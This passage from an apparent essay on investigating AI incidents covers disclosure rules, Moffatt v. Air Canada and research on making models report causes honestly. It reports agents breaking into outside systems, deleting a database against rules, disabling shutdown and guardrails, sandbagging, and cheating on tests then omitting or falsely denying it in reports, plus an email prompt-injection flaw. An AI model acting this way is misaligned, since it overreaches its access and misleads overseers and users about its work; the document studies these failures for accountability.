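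Medical guidance has to allow more, because an injured patient needs to know right away what happened. Under the *Canadian Disclosure Guidelines* (2011), staff explain the known facts and the patient's current care needs soon after the harm, without speculating. They discuss the reasons later, after an analysis. The British guidance *Openness and honesty when things go wrong*, from the regulators of doctors and nurses, permits more discussion of causes at the start. Under it, professionals should tell the patient what they know and believe to be true about what went wrong and why, and explain what is still uncertain.

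The British version may not be a good model for an assistant. It allows speakers to state a belief about the cause if they mark it as uncertain, but it is written for people who have examined the patient and read the notes, so their belief rests on some evidence. Under it, professionals also needn't take personal responsibility for faults that weren't theirs. The clothing shop's assistant took responsibility for an employee's typing error when it admitted to breaking an instruction it had followed.

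Companies also have a legal reason to choose their speakers carefully. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, lawyers can use a company's own statements against it, including statements by anyone it authorized to speak on the subject and by employees about matters within their jobs. A chatbot's confession fits this rule poorly because the rule defines a statement as something a person asserts. A lawyer could still argue that the company had adopted the chatbot's words, or present them as an example of what the product writes. Neither approach would make those words good evidence of what caused the incident. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence for comment. It would require lawyers who offer such evidence without an expert witness to show that it meets the reliability standards for expert testimony.

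The legal rules on apologies differ from place to place. Section 1160 of California's Evidence Code prevents lawyers from using an expression of sympathy to an accident victim as proof of liability, but it doesn't protect an admission of fault made at the same time. It would cover "I'm sorry for any harm caused" but not "it was a failure in safeguards." British Columbia's Apology Act protects both, so that people can apologize without fear of losing a lawsuit. A human speaker who knows these rules chooses words with the consequences in mind, whereas Grok's wording followed the user's request.

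### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal heard a claim about Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was planning to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death, and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the request.

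Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

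Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need to find out why it was wrong. It's unclear from the ruling whether the chatbot had drawn on an outdated page, misread the current one or made the rule up. Rivers also had no reason to consider a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

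*Moffatt* shows that a company can be held responsible for its assistant's words before anyone has established why it said them. The only admission came from a human employee. After seeing Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation, an Air Canada representative conceded, writing on the airline's behalf, that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

### The argument about "rogue" agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in separate tests. Much of the public discussion then turned to "rogue" agents. This raised the question of whether the software or the company had acted, as Air Canada had done earlier about its chatbot.

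Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejected that language at a Reuters event on September 25. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson sees such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability and maintained that "audit trails tell the real story". BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also suggested developers should be liable if the agents they instruct in security tests end up hacking someone. By the end of the month, the FTC was planning to demand information and compel testimony from executives.

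Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson's position is not law. Treating agents as tools also leaves some legal questions unsettled. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that American hacking laws fit agents poorly. Zweifel-Keegan gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies only if a person accessed a computer intentionally. If an agent is only a tool and nobody meant it to break in, there may be no one with the required intent.

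In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed case against the word, using OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff saw disallowed internet access on May 26 but did not act to shut the agents down. After a monitoring alert on June 27, they advised that the test could continue. After another alert in early July, they made partial repairs and resumed the work on July 7. The intrusion began within days. Nguyen and colleagues see the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards, and warn that an inquiry that begins with the model's behavior rather than management's decisions risks "building the company's defense for it".

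They are right that these decisions were causes. If OpenAI had stopped the test in June, the July intrusion would not have happened. But an incident can have several such causes, and the model's tendencies may be one of them. Anthropic ran eight Claude models through a simulated security task that they could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12%. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rates, partly because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehavior. Still, a gap that large suggests the choice of model mattered a great deal.

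Ferguson's comparison with a tool therefore works better as a rule about responsibility than as a description. The real incidents involving Claude models support his view, because the models were instructed to break into a target and their prompts did not limit which systems they could touch. But the PocketOS agent deleted a database against written rules. It used an access token that people had left within its reach, so the company is answerable whether or not the agent obeyed.

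"Rogue" is a poor word in either case because it implies that the agent's own will caused the incident, which nobody has established. An agent's confession, such as the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, also gives a cause that nobody has established.

### When rules about speaking protect the company

Rules about who may speak can also help an organization hide what it did. xAI insulted Reuters from its official press address. If Grok had referred all questions about itself to that address in February 2025, users might never have learned of Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump. Human insiders face the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

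Air-accident rules guard against this. Boeing has to stay quiet only until the NTSB releases information about the accident. The NTSB can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it publishes the factual record along with its conclusions. Federal law also keeps the agency's reports on the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from helping.

No agency independently investigates incidents involving AI assistants. The developer usually holds the logs, runs the tests, writes the account and stands to lose if the account is damaging. If lawmakers copied the limits on what parties to an investigation may say publicly, but didn't create an independent investigator, developers would benefit most.

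The objection to restraint is strongest where outsiders can check what an assistant discloses. Outsiders could check the February 2025 instruction because more than one user got Grok to reveal the same line. They had no such way to check the statement "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues." The public loses little when an assistant declines to guess at a cause or at its maker's plans, and much more when it declines to quote an instruction it can read.

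### How investigators establish a cause

Companies can also wrongly accept an assistant's explanation of its own behavior. When Anthropic first described three of its incidents, on July 30, 2026, it reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had written this in its reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It then tested the explanation with several other methods.

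All of them require good records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep every component's inputs and outputs, including the model's reasoning, and change logs for each version. To repeat an incident, investigators also need the exact model version and settings such as the temperature and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Such records can disappear quickly. In 2025, Anthropic stored conversations for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer kept nothing.

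Ezell and colleagues use a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 to show what is lost without records. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. Copilot may have failed to distinguish those instructions from a legitimate request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Readers can't tell from the published advisories which of these happened, although the two failures might need different fixes.

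Investigators who have the records can rerun the model from a chosen point and change one thing. Anthropic did this for the most serious incident, starting just before Claude Mythos 5 committed itself to a harmful plan. In some reruns, Anthropic changed the text Claude had just received to include clearer signs that the outside systems were real. The share of runs in which Claude acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting against them stayed at about 45%.

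Weakening Claude's belief that the systems were simulated did not reduce the harmful actions, as it should have if Claude had gone ahead only because of that belief. But when the text explicitly stated that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Claude never took the original action, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The belief therefore mattered only when the evidence was unambiguous, and Anthropic's July explanation was at best incomplete.

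Another set of reruns pointed to a different factor. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Claude 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, Claude never stopped. Anthropic suspects that Claude continued partly because it had already been doing the same thing. This evidence is limited because edited transcripts don't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and each rerun began with Claude's earlier misbehavior still in the context.

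The number of reruns matters as well. If the true rate of a behavior is p and an investigator makes n independent reruns, about 95% of the results will fall within roughly

2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. For a rate of 45%, that is 22 percentage points with 20 reruns and 5 points with 400. An investigator with 20 reruns of each version could easily miss a drop from 45% to 30%.

Anthropic also paused the transcript and asked Claude about its situation. Claude acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note its operators would not read. Despite this difference, Anthropic writes that it trusts Claude's reasoning and its answers to such questions more than the reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting reasoning and answers. That preference is hard to reconcile with its regret about the July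 report. Reruns are better evidence of what caused an action, since they don't depend on Claude knowing the cause.

Even a well-tested factor may leave the reason for an action unclear. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes an investigation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to make a small change to a software library. Old errors in the code blocked the change, and in 13% of runs the model found a way around them, against its instructions, when it should have fixed them. The investigators compared two explanations:

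- If the model was avoiding work, it should have used the workaround less often as they reduced the number of errors. It did.
- If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the same situation in the third person. It never did.

The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding work. They found no sign that it tried to hide this, but cautioned that their test might have missed a cover-up. The same source lists ten cases in which behavior that had looked sinister turned out to have a more innocent explanation, often a confusing prompt. In one case, models solving math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. The behavior disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

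Reruns can show what in the context influenced a model, but not how training gave the model its tendencies. For that, investigators can search the training data for similar behavior. They can also carry out an ablation, which here means training the model again without the suspect data D and comparing the results:

P(behavior | trained with D) − P(behavior | trained without D).

Ablation is the most direct way to test what caused a behavior, but it requires another round of training for each suspected cause. Anthropic searched its training records for the biased reasoning it had seen in Mythos 5. It found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training had not directly rewarded them. Adding more training on good conduct reduced the problem, but Anthropic still found no single root cause.

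In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

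An early outside investigation at OpenAI was less independent than an NTSB investigation, because OpenAI supplied the data and could decline to do so next time. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, took no payment to examine about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and speak with OpenAI's staff. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the METR and Redwood report also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked. Anthropic has since given METR wider access, initially for eight weeks, to investigate its own four incidents.

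Sometimes even the developer does not know what caused an incident. In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for two other agent incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026).

### Who must report a cause by law

Current law requires a causal account in only a few cases, and always from a company.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Is a cause required? |
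|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not explicitly; the provider must send relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU code of practice, chapter on safety and security | Providers that signed the chapter | The same | Yes, a root-cause analysis |
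| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No, a short description is enough |

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way for providers to show they comply with the Act. Ezell and colleagues discussed a draft that called for a root-cause analysis "as far as possible", and objected that the EU had not explained how to conduct one. The final version, from July 2025, keeps the requirement. Signatories must describe the outputs that led to a serious incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards. The first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm, and the final one within 60 days of resolving the incident, so the early reports can go out before anyone knows the cause. xAI signed the chapter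 containing these rules, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

California's law took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to explain why the model acted as it did.

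Both sets of rules apply only to severe cases. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's definition covers catastrophic risks and certain losses of control. Neither a wrong refund policy nor most of Grok's false explanations would meet either definition. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so a developer could volunteer a full causal account to the state without its users seeing it.

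## Training and instructing assistants to report what they did

Few incidents trigger a legal duty to report a cause, so users often have to rely on the assistant's account. Developers can make that account more reliable by training the assistant to report what it did, training it to say when it doesn't know the cause, or giving it the incident record.

Without special training, agents often leave misconduct they noticed out of their reports. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which an agent cheated on a task whose test conflicted with its specification. The agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of them, but only 55% of its reports to the user disclosed it even partly. Some of those disclosures called the special case a "calibration expectation", which would alert very few users. Models also differ a lot in how often they misreport.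 In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which examined agents' final reports after they broke a workplace rule, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 runs and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10.

### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

The agents in the first of these studies had the information and left it out, which training might correct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one way to do so. A confession is a separate report, requested after an answer, in which a model states where it broke its instructions. The training works as follows:

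1. The model answers the user, and the usual scoring software rewards the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have satisfied, including implied ones. It assesses whether the answer satisfied each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
4. A separate judge model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

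Because of the last step, a model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets more for admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to produce honesty even if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a false denial fools the judge with probability d and an honest admission convinces it with probability h. Admitting has the higher expected reward whenever h is greater than d. They expect h to be high because it is easier to check a fault the model has pointed out than to search an answer for every possible fault.

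OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by labeling sentences with false word counts, such as "(12)" or "(18)". The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

For the main results, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all answers, including the good ones. If a model misbehaved in half of its answers, 4.4% would mean that it concealed about 9% of its misbehavior, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it would have concealed 44%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a newsletter article about the research, gives a more useful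 breakdown. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. On five tests of whether it invented facts, the article reports these shares of all answers:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Invented something | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Invented nothing | 11% | 42.2% |

The model did not confess to about 7% of the facts it invented, but it confessed to inventing something in about 21% of the answers where it had not. A company that counted confessions to estimate how often its assistant invents facts would overestimate the rate.

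In their follow-up, Barak and Wu's team compared confessions before and after a newer training run. After training, the model was more likely to list its misbehavior as a broken instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure. This could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty, since a model that says it is unsure isn't necessarily hiding anything. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Confessions are therefore least useful for mistakes the model can't recognize.

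### Admitting a breach without explaining it

OpenAI's word-count example shows the difference between admitting a breach and explaining it. Under the heading "Why", the model's confession says that the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words. This explains why the instruction counts as broken, but not why the model broke it. The model came closer to giving a cause in the reasoning it wrote before its answer, where it noted that exact counts were hard to produce by hand and that it "should approximate".

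The difference also showed up in a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The test included a warning that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. Barak and colleagues found that this was the only evaluation where training seemed to make confessions worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay under the limit. It could have given this reason, because the warning was in its context.

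The researchers also tested whether confessions could reveal that a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, a monitoring model was worse at detecting the influence from the confession than from the original reasoning. The tests weren't designed for confessions, since following a hint doesn't necessarily break an instruction. But a user who asks "why did you do that?" is asking about this kind of influence.

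More confession training would not fix this when the cause is hidden. Suppose the clothing shop's assistant says it quoted 90 days because of an outdated page, and neither the model nor the judge can see whether the page or a typo was responsible. The judge has to give the explanation the same score either way, so training would reward a plausible cause whether or not it was true. A developer could plant the cause and tell the judge what it was, but the model would still see the same text whichever cause was planted. It could learn which cause is more common or learn to say that it doesn't know.

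A confession that comes too late can also be wrong about the breach. Once somebody has corrected the typo in the shop's prompt, a confession would contain the same false admission about the 30-day rule as an ordinary reply. A company that uses confessions should collect them immediately and store them with its logs.

### From school questions to secret aims

Training a model to admit small errors can also lead it to admit much more serious misbehavior. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about high-school subjects. In half of them, the assistant gave a wrong answer, then admitted it when the user asked whether the answer was true. The researchers then gave the model long tasks, with a system prompt that contained a secret aim and orders to keep it confidential. One aim was to book only American Airlines flights, even when they were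 far more expensive.

When asked afterward whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied having one. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. In response to further questions, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, and not on giving the wrong answers, most of the benefit disappeared. In another variation, they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to say what it believed had a large effect on its honesty about secret aims, but training it to admit errors as judged by the correct answers had little effect. The method seems to teach a model to report its beliefs, so a model that wrongly believed an outdated page had misled it would go on blaming the page.

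In every task, the model could read the secret aim in its context, as Grok could read its February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to aims a model acquires in training. The model also admitted to aims it had failed to carry out, so its admissions are evidence that it was told to do something, but not that it did it.

The training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicted with it. The rate fell from 72% to 61%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this problem by training the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model does its ordinary work. Other attempts have been less successful. In Anthropic's tests on models built to be dishonest, fine-tuning raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, according to *AI safety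 at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*.

Models also confess to things nobody trained them to do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four such traits, including self-promotion and inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a clearer example, in which a comparison model with no implanted misbehavior gave a specific, sinister account of its goals that depended largely on how the question was worded. Developers who train models to confess therefore also need to check whether models without the misbehavior confess to it.

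### Learning to say "I don't know"

When the evidence doesn't identify a cause, the honest answer is to say so. Researchers call declining to answer abstention, and they can train it by rewarding it. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. If its answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so abstaining pays when r is greater than 2p − 1. With r = 0, the model should abstain whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right.

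Suppose outdated pages cause 40% of the refund errors at a shop, and nothing in the context shows what caused a particular error. The shop's assistant should say it doesn't know. If an edit log in the context makes a typo 95% likely, the assistant should name the typo. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

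The danger is that a model learns to say "I cannot know" in every case. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen in a common form of reinforcement learning that generates several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, the replies to a hard question may all be wrong answers or abstentions. If half score −1 and half score 0, the average is −0.5, so every abstention is reinforced. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help if abstaining still scores higher than a wrong answer. The model can end up abstaining so often that it never produces the correct answers that would teach it to answer.

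Models that search for information may also abstain because it is less work than looking for evidence, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls "lazy refusal". It reduces the reward for abstaining on questions the model can probably answer, and penalizes the model when it abstains too often overall. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) mixes unrelated text into sufficient evidence, so the model has to find the answer to earn its reward. This method would suit incident logs, where the relevant line is usually surrounded by irrelevant ones. A developer could do the same with staged incidents, leaving the decisive log entry in half of them and removing it from the rest.

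An assistant should also distinguish "the log doesn't show the cause" from "I couldn't work it out". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that was trained to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and also gives that reply to answerable questions that are too hard for it. If an assistant couldn't work out the cause of an incident, it is worth showing the log to an engineer, who might find the cause there.

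Partial evidence is particularly risky. In *CLADE* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B abstained 83.8% of the time when given a page that didn't address the question, but 55.3% of the time when the page gave only the general category of the answer. The other small models showed a similar drop. A log entry reading "configuration change, Monday" might likewise lead an assistant to guess which setting changed.

The conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that a confident earlier claim by the assistant made a Gemma model 31.9 percentage points less likely to abstain when the evidence didn't settle the question. A user who insisted on a claim made gpt-oss 41.3 points more likely to abstain, but this result is hard to interpret because the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and "I can't confirm that" counted as abstaining. Neither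 experiment asked models about their own misbehavior, but conversations after an incident often include both a confident mistake and an insistent user.

### An instruction against inventing a past

Developers can also try telling a model not to invent things. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, studied models that make up a life story to build rapport. When a user described a personal experience and invited the model to respond in kind, one model invented a past for itself on 39% of turns. It claimed to have had pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. It still did this on 22% of turns with a plain assistant prompt, so it wasn't just playing a role set by its instructions. Telling the model that it had no past cut the rate from 39% to 1%. Adding an unrelated rule as a placebo did not, which suggests that the instruction's content mattered.

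This is an impressive result for a single instruction, but there is good reason to doubt that an instruction against inventing causes would work as well. As Chen points out, any claim a model makes to a personal past is false by construction. The model can therefore follow the no-past instruction by avoiding a recognizable kind of sentence, without checking any evidence. But "I relied on an outdated policy" is worded the same whether it is true or false. Forbidding the shop's assistant to name any cause would prevent false explanations, but also accurate ones based on a page it could still read. Applied literally, the no-past instruction would even rule out "I told you that you had 90 days", which is true and easy to check.

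An assistant instructed not to give unsupported causes might also keep giving them and only add a hedge, writing "this was probably an outdated policy" where it used to write "this was an outdated policy". To test for this, a developer could stage incidents with and without decisive evidence of the cause in the context, and compare the instruction with a placebo. The instruction works if it reduces false explanations when that evidence is absent and preserves correct ones when it is present.

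### Giving the assistant the incident record

Training and instructions can't supply evidence that the model lacks. The company can supply it by adding the relevant parts of the incident record, or a dated finding from its investigators, to the context. It can also require the assistant to cite that evidence whenever it names a cause.

Suppose that on Monday night an employee of the shop typed 90 instead of 30 in the system prompt, and the shop's document index began returning last year's policy page. The shop has reversed both changes by the time the customer asks on Wednesday. What the assistant can accurately say depends on what information the shop gives it.

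| Material in the context | What the assistant can report | What remains unknown to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's conversation and today's prompt | It quoted 90 days, and the rule is now 30 | Whether it broke an instruction, and why it was wrong |
| Dated prompt versions and the retrieval log as well | Its instructions said 90 days, and so did the page it retrieved | Which of the two caused the error |
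| A finding based on reruns as well | The typo caused most of the errors | Why the employee made the typo |

The second row already prevents the assistant from falsely admitting that it ignored its instructions, but it doesn't establish the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that establishing the cause requires a rerun in which only the suspected factor changes.

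Reruns also need to be checked against the original run, because an investigator who only compares them with each other could miss a flaw they all share. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of 24 test situations, and the copies always agreed with one another. But they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations, and in 20 when simulated tool failures were more frequent. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. These tests used a fixed program instead of a language model, so they don't show how much such differences would change an assistant's behavior.

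Some companies already investigate failures in roughly this way. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery business's customer-service agent, whose tasks include handling refunds. A separate, more capable model inspects the agent's conversations and links each conclusion to specific evidence, and an independent reviewer challenges the result. For each confirmed failure, the system gathers the full conversation, the tool results, the policy and prompt the agent was given, and any recent changes to them. Where possible, it reruns the case while varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If it can't isolate the cause, it records several causes or labels the cause unknown.

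Jiang and colleagues judge each failure by the policy in force when it happened, which would prevent the shop's mistake about the 30-day rule. They also keep later information out of the corrections they train on. For example, if a tool had reported only that an order was "not picked up" and the agent said the food was still being prepared, the correction removes that claim but can't add a status that became known later. Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. This is good evidence that the system as a whole works, but it doesn't show how often the system identified the right cause. The system also reports its findings to engineers, and a company would still need to decide which of them the assistant may give to customers.

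Given such a finding, the shop's assistant could reply, "On Tuesday my instructions gave the return period as 90 days. The shop's Thursday report found that this typing error caused most of the wrong answers." If a customer asks on Wednesday, before the report is out, the assistant should say that the shop is still investigating, if the record says so. Once the report is in the context, replying "I can't know why I said that" would be a failure of the trained caution described above.

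### When the supplied account is wrong or self-serving

Suppose the shop is embarrassed by its employee's typo and gives the assistant a notice blaming "a temporary AI malfunction". The assistant cites the notice, as required, so the customer can see where the explanation came from, but the explanation is still false. If the assistant writes "I malfunctioned" without citing the notice, the customer may take this for independent confirmation, much as readers could mistake xAI's findings for Grok's own when they appeared on Grok's account.

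Supplying the dated prompt versions along with the notice would make the conflict visible, but the assistant might not point it out. The shop also writes the system prompt and could tell the assistant to stick to the notice. Even without such an instruction, models don't always report a source accurately. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared how faithfully models relay sources that agree and disagree with views they acquired in training. Llama 3.1 8B was faithful to 97.1% of the agreeing sources and 89.9% of the opposing ones, and the gap widened from about 7 to 12 percentage points when it reasoned step by step. The study didn't involve incident reports, but a model trained to describe itself as careful and honest might similarly soften a finding that it had been careless and dishonest.

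An honest company can also give a wrong or incomplete account, as Anthropic did in its July 30 report on Claude's attacks on real systems. If Claude had been told to cite that report, it would have repeated the mistake until someone replaced the document. If Claude names the investigator and the date, as in "according to Anthropic's July 30 report", users can at least look for a newer version.

If the assistant also passes on log entries showing the mistyped line and the hours it was in use, the shop's customer could see that the notice about a malfunction doesn't match the evidence. But the shop chooses which log entries to release, and if it leaves out the prompt history, neither the customer nor the assistant can tell that anything is missing.

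## Training models to describe what fine-tuning changed in them

A company can leave a fine-tune out of the records it gives its assistant, but the fine-tune still changes the model's weights. Since 2025, researchers have been training models to describe such changes in plain language. If this worked well, developers could learn about one cause of misbehavior that never appears in the assistant's context.

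### What models can describe without extra training

Some fine-tuned models can already describe their new behavior, as Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). As Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues explain in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks, without naming it. The models could then report that they were risk-seeking, although nothing in their context indicated it.

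*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of Betley's tests on open-weight models. One test was a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word without using the word itself.

| Trained behavior | Example question | Answers that described the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
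| Writing insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | The same, with another list | 68% |

A model that answered "risk or safety?" at random would be right half the time, so these rates are less impressive than they look. A simpler explanation than self-knowledge is that fine-tuning pushes all of a model's answers toward risk, so it answers "risk" for the same reason that it picks the riskier gamble. Consistent with this, Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same answers by adding one fixed pattern to the activations of a model they had not fine-tuned. Plunkett and colleagues likewise allow that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself a risk-taker.

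An investigator might not care which explanation is right, since a report that varies with the fine-tune is informative however the model produces it. A bigger problem is that models often fail to describe their fine-tuned behaviors unless they are trained to do so. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models of three sizes a range of unusual behaviors. Without further training, the models described those behaviors less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites evidence that models are especially poor at this when a behavior appears only in response to a narrow trigger.

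### Reporting how much each factor mattered

Plunkett and colleagues ran a test that is harder to pass by luck. They invented 100 characters with random preferences, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

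where w₁ to w₅ are the weights and x₁ to x₅ are the attributes, put on a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then used the models' new choices to infer which weights they were applying, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights. The table shows how well the stated weights correlated with the inferred ones.

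| Training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Examples of choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Examples of choices, then of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models could not have guessed the answers from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found for people describing their own decisions is about 0.80.

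Training on accurate reports also helped the models describe preferences that nobody had instilled. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's ordinary preferences mostly follow common sense, so an outsider could guess many of them.

Even a perfect report of this kind would cover only a tendency, not the 50 examples that the tendency came from.

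### Training one adapter on many models

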